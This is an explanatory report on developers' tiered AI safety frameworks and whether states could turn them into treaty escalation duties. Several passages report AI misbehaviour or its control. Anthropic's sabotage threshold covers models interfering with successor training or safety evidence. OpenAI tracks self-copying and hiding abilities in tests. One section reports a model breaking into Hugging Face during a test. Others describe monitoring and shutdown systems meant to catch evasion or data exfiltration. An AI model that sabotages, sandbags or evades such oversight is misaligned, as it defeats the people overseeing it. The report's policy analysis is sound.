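# Developers' tiered AI safeguard levels and whether states could turn them into binding escalation duties

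## What a safeguard tier is, and what an escalation duty between states would be

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable, general-purpose AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks are divided into tiers, each of which pairs a described level of ability with a set of safeguards. The safeguards become stricter as the ability becomes more dangerous, starting with closer testing, then adding stronger protection against theft, then limits on who may use the model, and, as a last resort, a halt to release or development. Developers write these frameworks for themselves. A newer question is whether states could adopt the same structure as a treaty obligation to one another.

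A tier is a conditional commitment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, calls an "if-then commitment". For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer strengthens its security, controls access to the model and monitors its use in real time. The developer decides all this in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that a firm that sets its thresholds, tests and safeguards before it builds a model can deal with a safety problem on principle rather than by improvising.

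### The Seoul commitments

METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic released the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Few others followed at first. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and would each publish a framework before the next summit, in France. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. The twelve are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42.

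AGORA's archive copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists eight commitments. Signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless adequately reduced, monitor how close a model came to them, and explain how they would keep risk below them.

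The fourth commitment is the most important. A signatory promises to continue developing or deploying a model only if it assesses that the risk remaining after safeguards is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. The other commitments are to invest in better methods, assign responsibility inside the company, and report publicly on how it carries out its promises. A company may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but it should still share the details with trusted parties such as its home government.

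Each company that signed the Seoul commitments sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has stayed below them. The companies called the commitments voluntary and reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. Under one clause, the thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which the companies' home governments are party. If those governments joined a treaty on AI tiers, the companies would therefore be expected to align their thresholds with it, though this clause is also voluntary.

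The states at Seoul took on less. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they set themselves the "ambition" of developing proposals with companies, civil society and academics for discussion before the French summit.

Companies have kept the promise to publish unevenly. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the original sixteen signatories had grown to twenty. An undated METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In its December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development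 in eight. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no condition for halting development, though all four were among the original sixteen, which had promised at Seoul not to develop a model at all in the extreme case.

### The six elements of a tier

A tier has six elements: a capability threshold, a test, a person who decides, a response, a deadline and a way back down. A tier for biological weapons shows how they fit together. The example here is the lower of the two levels, called High, in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025. (OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this document, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.)

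The capability threshold describes in words what a model can do. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, which METR reproduces, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI judges whether the help is meaningful by comparing it with what the same person could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Because the year is fixed, the threshold does not move as rival models improve. The threshold is only a proxy for risk, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, because the harm a model does also depends on who gets hold of it and what they want.

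Developers can't let novices try to build a weapon, so they test whether a model has parts of the ability to help them. Some work with biologists to write difficult questions and then compare the model's long answers with those of experts. METR reports that Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which examine how much access to a model helps novices with a task. Anthropic also checked whether the model could automate part of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open-source set of biology questions. Such tests are useful only if they bring out everything the model can do, and seven of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed include an intention to ensure this. Developers may test before release, before and during training, or, in the Frontier Model Forum's example, each time capability has grown by a fixed multiple such as two, four or six. Some also set an alert threshold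 below the actual one, so that they have warning before a model reaches it.

Test scores have to be interpreted, so somebody must decide whether a model has reached the threshold. A finding that it has is the trigger that puts the response into effect. At OpenAI, everyone involved in this decision belongs to the company or its foundation. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions.

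In precautionary activation, a developer treats its own doubt about whether a model is dangerous as sufficient reason to apply stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each did this for new models during 2025, because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon.

The response is what the developer must then do. At the High level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deployment until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Most frameworks have two kinds of safeguards. One protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls. The other governs use, through measures such as restricted access and refusal of dangerous requests. A framework may also require a pause if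 these safeguards are inadequate. When only a handful of firms had frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that all of them included a commitment to take action, such as restricting development and release, where effective safeguards were missing. METR's later count of eight and nine out of twelve suggests that this was no longer true once more firms had frameworks.

Most deadlines in these documents are events rather than dates. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a High model before the company deploys it, and for a model at the upper level, Critical, during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A developer can always meet such a deadline by postponing the event. But a deadline tied to release leaves the company free to use the model internally in the meantime. OpenAI's practice as of November 2026 partly closes that gap,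 with one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to outsiders. Other wording is looser. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 and since replaced, said that if a model needed AI Safety Level 3 safeguards (the levels are numbered after laboratory biosafety levels) and Anthropic could not supply them at once, the company would "act promptly" to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. The policy did not specify how many days that allowed.

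The least developed element of these frameworks is the return to a lower tier. A developer that has paused needs to know what would let it resume, and one that has applied heavy safeguards as a precaution needs to know what evidence would let it lift them. The Frontier Model Forum says that frameworks "may" include criteria for when it is safe to continue, which makes such criteria optional. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did allow deployment if the model's abilities were far enough from the thresholds for the lower standard to suffice, or if the company had put the higher safeguards in place and assessed the model again. METR's list of nine common elements doesn't include returning to a lower tier. It does include updating the policy, which all twelve developers provide for, so a developer can also leave a tier by changing how the tier is defined.

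### From a promise to a treaty duty

A company that departs from its framework has broken a promise. Its staff, its customers and the press may object, but the company wrote the text and can change it. Anthropic still called its policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced the third version in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the twelve frameworks, also found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

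A domestic legal duty makes the company answerable to a state, whose authorities can investigate it and whose courts can penalize it. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The developer still writes the text, but ignoring that text puts it in breach of the law.

A treaty generally binds only the states that have agreed to it. An AI company is not a party and cannot breach it, so states that want a treaty to govern what companies do must each pass and enforce domestic law. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. Every party must forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the treaty forbids the state itself to do, and must back the ban with criminal penalties. A state cannot excuse a breach by pointing to a gap in its own law. Under a treaty on AI tiers, California's statute might help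 the United States meet its obligations, but the United States as a whole would be responsible for meeting them.

Treaty duties also differ in how much they demand. A duty of result requires a state to achieve an outcome. Suppose states agreed that no developer may release a model above the novice threshold for biological weapons without specified safeguards. Under a duty of result, a state would be in breach as soon as a company under its authority released such a model without them, however carefully the state had supervised the company. A duty of effort, which lawyers usually call due diligence, requires a state to take proper measures to prevent such a release, including adequate laws, competent inspectors and real enforcement. If a company deceived a diligent regulator and released the model anyway, the state would not be in breach of this duty.

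Other states can judge a duty of result more easily than a duty of effort, because they need only establish what happened. But governments are wary of accepting a duty of result where the conduct belongs to private firms and the measurements are uncertain. They accept duties of effort more readily, but then have to argue over how much effort was enough. A single treaty can contain both, requiring a result for acts the state fully controls, such as sending a notice by a certain day, and effort where the result depends on a company.

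An escalation duty is a legal obligation that becomes stricter in defined steps as a danger approaches or passes a set threshold. Between states, it might work as follows. If a developer's tests show that a model has reached the alert threshold for biological weapons, the developer's home state must require closer testing and inform the other parties. If further tests show that the model has passed the capability threshold, the state must ensure that the developer secures the weights and adds safeguards before release. If the safeguards fail, the state must stop the release or the training.

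This sequence adds notice to other governments and a consequence for breach to the six elements of a tier. States have accepted strict terms for notice elsewhere. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international health emergency. If a state breached the duty, other parties might demand an explanation, bring the case before a treaty body, or withdraw benefits that the treaty gives.

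Developers have begun to propose common tiers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested shared limits on capability, with companies showing that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass one. They left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments might have, as InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026).

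States that wanted an escalation duty would thus start from texts that companies wrote for their own use. They might copy a sentence about what a novice can do with a model's help into a treaty almost unchanged. A decision by the developer's own leadership is harder to carry over, because other governments would have to rely on it. States would need to work out which of the six elements they could copy and which they would have to write anew.

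## How the main developers' tiers are built

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three companies to publish safety frameworks, and they built them differently. Anthropic began with numbered sets of safeguards, then switched in February 2026 to a table that separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and has been rewriting its framework since August 2026. Google DeepMind pairs its capability thresholds with alert thresholds.

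### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, 2023 to 2025

When Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023, the term covered both models and the safeguards around them. From October 2024 it covered only the safeguards, which let the company match specific safeguards to specific abilities. Each level has a deployment standard, which governs how customers and employees may use a model, and a security standard, which protects the model from theft.

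The last version of this scheme, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), had four capability thresholds: two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for the automation of AI research and development (AI R&D).

| Threshold | What the model can do | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them | ASL-3 deployment and security standards |
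| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 standards expected, but not yet written |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security standard, and a written case that risks from models with misaligned goals are acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate progress in AI | At least the ASL-4 security standard; a written case also expected |

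Cyberattacks had no threshold. The company said it would keep assessing that ability and decide later what safeguards it called for.

Testing had two stages. In the first, the company checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full. A model qualified if its effective compute had grown fourfold, or if six months of improvements to fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the extra computing power that would have produced it, so it includes better algorithms as well as more hardware. In the second stage, a comprehensive assessment, staff had to map the most likely routes to harm, test the model for the skills those routes required, and forecast whether further training would change the results. They tested versions without safety training, because a model that refuses dangerous questions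 may still be able to answer them, and an attacker may find a way past the refusal.

Anthropic required itself to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Its ordinary procedure therefore included activating stronger safeguards as a precaution when a test was inconclusive.

The results went into a Capability Report, and a Safeguards Report described the protections. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether each report was good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the board's members. The procedure did not give the board or the trust a vote on the decision.

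The ASL-3 standards set results that Anthropic had to achieve, along with some specific measures. For deployment, the company had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to obtain seriously dangerous help consistently. It also needed a way to find and fix weaknesses quickly. For security, it had to protect the model's weights against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders. It did not have to stop a state that targeted Anthropic specifically, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. The company expected the security standard to require the work of roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees.

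If the safeguards were not ready, the company could use faster substitutes that gave the same assurance. If no substitute was adequate, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. Training could then resume even if the deployment standard was still unmet. A withdrawn model could return once the company met the deployment standard.

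### From listed controls to safety arguments

Anthropic had begun to move away from fixed requirements well before it replaced the scheme. Its first policy, from 2023, specified tests in advance and set figures for how to run them, such as requiring testers to use 1 percent of a model's training compute to bring out its abilities. In October 2024 the company replaced these rules with a general requirement to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or raise the alarm long before a model was dangerous, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

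The same revision made the safeguards less specific. The policy now set a standard of protection, and a separate web page listed the controls Anthropic planned to use to meet it. These controls included automated filters on questions and answers, a rule that more than one person must approve access to the model weights, and decoy weight files that would expose an intruder. The company called these descriptions non-binding.

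The next level, ASL-4, was harder to describe. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below, because abilities did not fall naturally into discrete levels. Version 2.2 of its policy still had no description of ASL-4. In its current policy, Anthropic says a specific list of controls for future levels proved "overly rigid". It prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and which attackers the argument must cover. It keeps the name ASL for safeguards already in place.

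A company writing in 2023 could not know which defences would work against the attacks of 2026, so a list might have committed it to useless measures and left out necessary ones. But an outsider can check a list much more easily than an argument. An inspector can find out whether two people must approve access to the weights, but must decide how much evidence is enough before judging whether a company has made a "strong argument" that theft is unlikely. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate and that, where governments regulate, countries harmonise their standards of evidence.

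### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Four smaller revisions followed, the last of which, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The policy centres on a table that sets out Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry at each of four thresholds. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because the overall risk depends on what every developer does. It therefore no longer makes an unconditional promise to pause.

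The lowest threshold is close to the old CBRN-3 but covers only chemical and biological weapons. If a model reaches this threshold, its developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic itself promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones. It expects to meet the industry standard continuously but does not guarantee this.

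The gap between the columns widens at the second threshold, which concerns new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if it can take the place of a scarce specialist. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which without the model would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred people in the world. The security suggested in the industry column is roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND, which is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. In its own column, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers on detecting such threats, but it does not promise the fourth RAND level.

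The third threshold covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that could sabotage its work. In the near term, this is most likely to happen at an AI company, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. A developer at this threshold should argue that its systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The argument can be simple while models are too weak to do much damage unnoticed. As they improve, it will probably need evidence from monitoring, code review and tests of whether the models tend to deceive. Anthropic itself promises to describe all this in its published reports.

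The fourth threshold concerns AI systems that automate research, and Anthropic measures it only for AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If a normal year's improvement equalled that from a ninefold increase in effective compute, the doubled rate would equal that from an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Progress is compared with both the rate the company would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

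Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. The July revision covered a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down, so the overall pace of progress stays level. Anthropic decided that a model in this situation would not have crossed the threshold, because nothing would suggest that progress was about to accelerate further. A state that adopted this threshold would have to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help, which it could not do by testing a single model.

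Two kinds of published document now serve much of the purpose of the old levels. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets goals for improving its safeguards. It then reports whether it has met them. The goals are not firm commitments, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken one merely because it has failed to reach it. Anthropic reported that by April 2026 it had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal review of how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

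The other document is a Risk Report, which the company promises every three to six months. It covers every publicly available model, and any internal model whose risks from sabotage or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. For each kind of threat, the company must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, state whether a model has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. If a new internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research, the company must also analyze it separately within 30 days, but the 30 days start only when the company itself decides that the model poses such risks.

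The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve a report if it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger from rival models. Outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that has passed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers see a nearly complete text and publish their criticisms, but they cannot stop a release.

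### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has kept a simpler structure. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks three categories of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI also studies a further group of risks, including a model's ability to copy itself or to hide its abilities during tests, but has not set thresholds for them.

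In biology, the High threshold covers models that could help a novice with a known threat. The Critical threshold covers models that could help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or that could carry out the whole process using laboratory equipment without human involvement. In cybersecurity, a model at the High level can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown software flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, without a person involved. It also reaches that level if it can plan and run a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

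OpenAI rates a model High for AI self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It rates a model Critical if the model is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold for the same danger is a doubling of the rate of progress. A threefold acceleration could put a model in Anthropic's highest tier but below OpenAI's highest tier. States therefore have no single industry threshold for automated research to adopt.

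As with Anthropic, two reports inform the decision. OpenAI already produced Capabilities Reports on what its models could do, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* says the 2025 revision added Safeguards Reports on how well the protections work. Because OpenAI now often updates models without fully retraining them, it also planned closer reviews and automated tests that it could run at each update. The Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendations on this evidence, but OpenAI's leadership can reject them.

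At the Critical level, the duty to have safeguards begins during development, and OpenAI's framework also includes a narrowly worded pause. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The company can therefore resume once it has worked out what the safeguards should be, but it must still reduce the risk sufficiently as development continues.

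OpenAI designed its highest tier, Critical, as a set of conditions for continuing, and models at this level can be released outside the company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, placed a model at this level for the first time, for its cyber abilities. By 27 October, OpenAI had released a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, with the protections it had built for Astra.

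OpenAI (2026) introduced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". In the new framework, OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, though it describes its methods for some of these assessments as early-stage. The Preparedness Framework divides the risks differently and has no tracked category called loss of control.

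### OpenAI's rewrite and its stage reviews

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI cited two signs of growing risk. One of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and early evidence suggested that Astra might be at the Critical level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI believed its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building.

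The new framework had apparently not appeared by late October, when Help Net Security still cited the April 2025 version to explain how OpenAI had classified Terra. But OpenAI had changed its practice in the meantime. One new rule requires constant monitoring when the company uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, on its most capable models. According to Constantin, the monitoring software examines every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes. It is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. The rule applies to any model at least as capable as one named Sol. Unlike the triggers for High and Critical, this one compares a model with an earlier one and doesn't require anyone to decide whether a novice could build a weapon with it.

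OpenAI has begun to ask for safety arguments in addition to safeguards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier model before they continue any reinforcement learning on it. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. Nuclear power and aviation already use such cases. OpenAI calls safety cases for frontier AI an aspiration because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It says it is still working on a framework to make these practices official.

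OpenAI's safety reviews treat research, internal use and external use as separate stages. Its post of 18 November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes different protections for each.

During research the main protection is containment. OpenAI has rebuilt its systems so that frontier models in training have no live connection to the internet, according to IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese summary of the post. The models run inside virtual machines with limited permissions, behind further network barriers. A system called the Control Room can stop a research model from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. The company built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not written a shutdown method for its own experiment.

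Internal use exposes the company to more risk, because employees may connect a model to the internet, their messages, the company's code and its internal systems. Containment offers less protection here. According to IT Home, OpenAI relies more on the model behaving as intended, and on live monitoring for attempts to evade restrictions or send confidential data where it should not go. At the external stage, OpenAI turns to protecting against misuse and misaligned behaviour on a large scale.

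These reviews can cover models that tiers miss, because they take place whenever a model is about to reach more people or systems, even if its tests were reassuring. A tier begins when a model reaches a certain ability. A treaty could benefit from using changes of stage as triggers, since other governments could more easily agree that a model had moved from research to internal use than that it could give a novice meaningful help. But the review would still require judgement about how dangerous the model was.

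The limits OpenAI's leaders proposed on 1 December would change the threshold itself. InfoCom reports that they want to base shared limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other tests. To go beyond the first limit, a developer would have to meet criteria focused on whether it can still monitor what its models do, which OpenAI has found harder as models improve. A number would be less open to interpretation than a description of a novice's abilities. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become more dangerous while its score stayed the same.

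### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and version 3.0 in September 2025. The framework's capability thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. To define one, the company identifies ways a model might contribute to a severe harm, then determines the minimum capability it would need to do so. Version 3.0 sets these levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and the automation of AI research. It also takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

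The company tests whether a model is approaching one of these levels. Each "early warning" test has an alert threshold set below the Critical Capability Level to leave a safety margin. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the Critical Capability Level, according to Google's 2025 model card. Google thought a revised version might reach that level within months. It responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

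The size of the margin depends on how often a developer tests, because the margin must be larger than the growth in effective compute between tests. If a company tests at each fourfold increase, a model that scores just below the alert threshold may have four times as much effective compute by its next test. If a threefold increase is enough to carry it to the dangerous level, it could cross that level between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy followed this logic, with a test at each fourfold increase and a sixfold margin. In principle, that left room for a further 50% increase after the fourfold one.

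Such figures assume that a developer can predict how quickly a dangerous ability will grow. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its methods could not predict a margin with confidence, and it removed the sixfold figure. In one domain, its tests had not been designed to establish that margin. Improvements after the initial training are another difficulty, because better instructions or tools can strengthen a model without a new training run. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used a six-month limit for these improvements because the company had no measure of their effect. It also had a separate alert threshold for automated research, based on whether a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

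Once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind combines the two approaches that Anthropic tried one after the other. For security, its framework recommends a RAND security level for each capability level, from level 2 for CBRN weapons to level 4 for full automation of AI research. For deployment, the developers write a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before release. Version 3.0 of the framework extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the Critical Capability Levels for AI research.

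### How the other frameworks compare

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in February 2025, and xAI adopted its own that August. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and assesses how much a model would help someone cause one. Microsoft rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and must reduce any high or critical risk before release. Amazon sets thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

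xAI uses numbers. Its framework would allow release if a model answers fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted questions, such as requests for help with weapons. This is a test of the safeguards, and a model with very dangerous knowledge can pass if it reliably refuses to share it. The result therefore says little about what a thief could do with the weights.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025, is a guide for AI developers in general. A red line marks an intolerable risk, and a yellow line below it gives early warning. The lines create three zones. In the green zone, a developer may release a model and monitor it routinely. In the yellow zone, it must strengthen safeguards and control the release. In the red zone, it must suspend development, deployment or both. The yellow line serves the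 same purpose as Google DeepMind's alert threshold, so Chinese, American and British readers would already have this part of the design in common.

Developers revise these texts often, and the table gives the date of each version it describes.

| Framework | Form of the tiers | Who decides | Response | Pause in development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Four thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and trust too | Mostly argued | Only in stated competitive conditions |
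| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical | Company leadership | Safeguards judged sufficient | At Critical, until safeguards are specified |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Alert thresholds and Critical Capability Levels | Internal governance body | Security listed, deployment argued | Yes |
| Meta, February 2025 | Moderate, high and critical risk | Senior leadership | Access limits listed by level | At critical |
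| Microsoft, February 2025 | Low to critical risk | Executive officers | Safeguards until risk is medium or lower | If it cannot reduce the risk |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Critical capability thresholds | Senior leadership | Safeguards judged sufficient | No; deployment only |
| xAI, August 2025 | Limits on test scores | Internal risk owners | Safeguards until scores are low enough | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | Yellow and red lines | The developer that adopts it | Listed by zone | In the red zone |

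All eight texts link evidence about a model to what a developer should do next, and all leave the main decision with the developer. METR lists internal and external oversight among the elements that developers' policies have in common, but oversight by outsiders usually means advice or a published review. Anthropic goes further than most by requiring its trust's approval in some cases, though the trust is part of the company's own governance. None of the texts gives states a template for letting a government overrule a decision made by a developer in another country.

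The responses range from instructions to standards of proof. The Chinese zones and Meta's access limits set out fairly directly what a developer should do, while Anthropic's industry column mostly sets out what a developer should prove. The newer texts tend to favour proof, as OpenAI's work on safety cases also suggests. This gives treaty drafters less to copy, because the stricter the tier, the more the developer has to decide for itself which safeguards are enough.

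The frameworks differ most on whether and when a developer would pause. Microsoft would pause whenever it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, and Meta would pause when a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe that the company cannot prevent by other means. OpenAI's pause would last until it has specified safeguards, and Anthropic's would depend partly on its competitors. Because Amazon's and xAI's frameworks have no pause condition, a treaty that contained only the terms common to all eight frameworks would let a developer keep training a model while it looked for safeguards that worked.

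## The case for building international duties on these tiers

Developers disagree about when to pause, but their frameworks share the idea of deciding how to respond to a dangerous ability before a model has it. Supporters of a treaty on AI tiers believe governments could use this idea too. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on it with METR in 2023, set out the argument in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He wrote mainly about companies and regulators, but he doubted that voluntary promises would stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He expected the approach to need regulation and "likely even international coordination".

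### Agreeing before the danger is certain

Governments that disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous will also disagree about how strictly to regulate it now. Karnofsky's solution is a conditional rule. Suppose one government expects AI to help terrorists build biological weapons within a year, and another doubts that it ever will. Both can still agree that if a model gains this ability, its developer must protect it with certain safeguards. The first government expects the safeguards to be required soon, while the second expects the rule to require little more than testing. Karnofsky described this as a compromise between people with different forecasts, but states could make the same compromise.

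The rule has to be specific enough for both sides to recognise when it applies. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model reaches the trigger if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, such as more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in a form that reliably withholds such advice from a determined user, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

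He thought the same method could calm the dispute over open models, whose weights anyone can download. The two sides could discuss which abilities would make open release too dangerous, instead of arguing about whether it is good or bad. States have a particular interest in settling this because a developer can't recall published weights, so a permissive rule in one country exposes all the others to the risk.

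In 2024 Karnofsky could tell sceptics that the duties would demand little at first, because he thought that even the best models were not close to the trigger. That has changed for some tiers. Three developers applied stronger biological safeguards as a precaution in 2025, and OpenAI placed a model at its Critical level for cyberattacks in September 2026. A treaty that used those thresholds would impose burdens from its first day, many of them on the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The duties would still demand little at first only if they were tied to abilities that no model is close to having. But a government that held back in 2024 because the danger was hypothetical has less reason to hold back now.

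### Learning from the companies' experience

Treaty negotiators would also have a working design to start from. Karnofsky saw the voluntary frameworks as prototypes in which companies would try out different tests and safeguards, and regulators could later adopt the ones that worked. In the timetable he sketched, more institutions would publish commitments over the next one or two years, industry standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation might be possible after "two or so years". California and the European Union now have legal requirements for frontier developers, roughly on his schedule. States have not yet agreed on an international equivalent.

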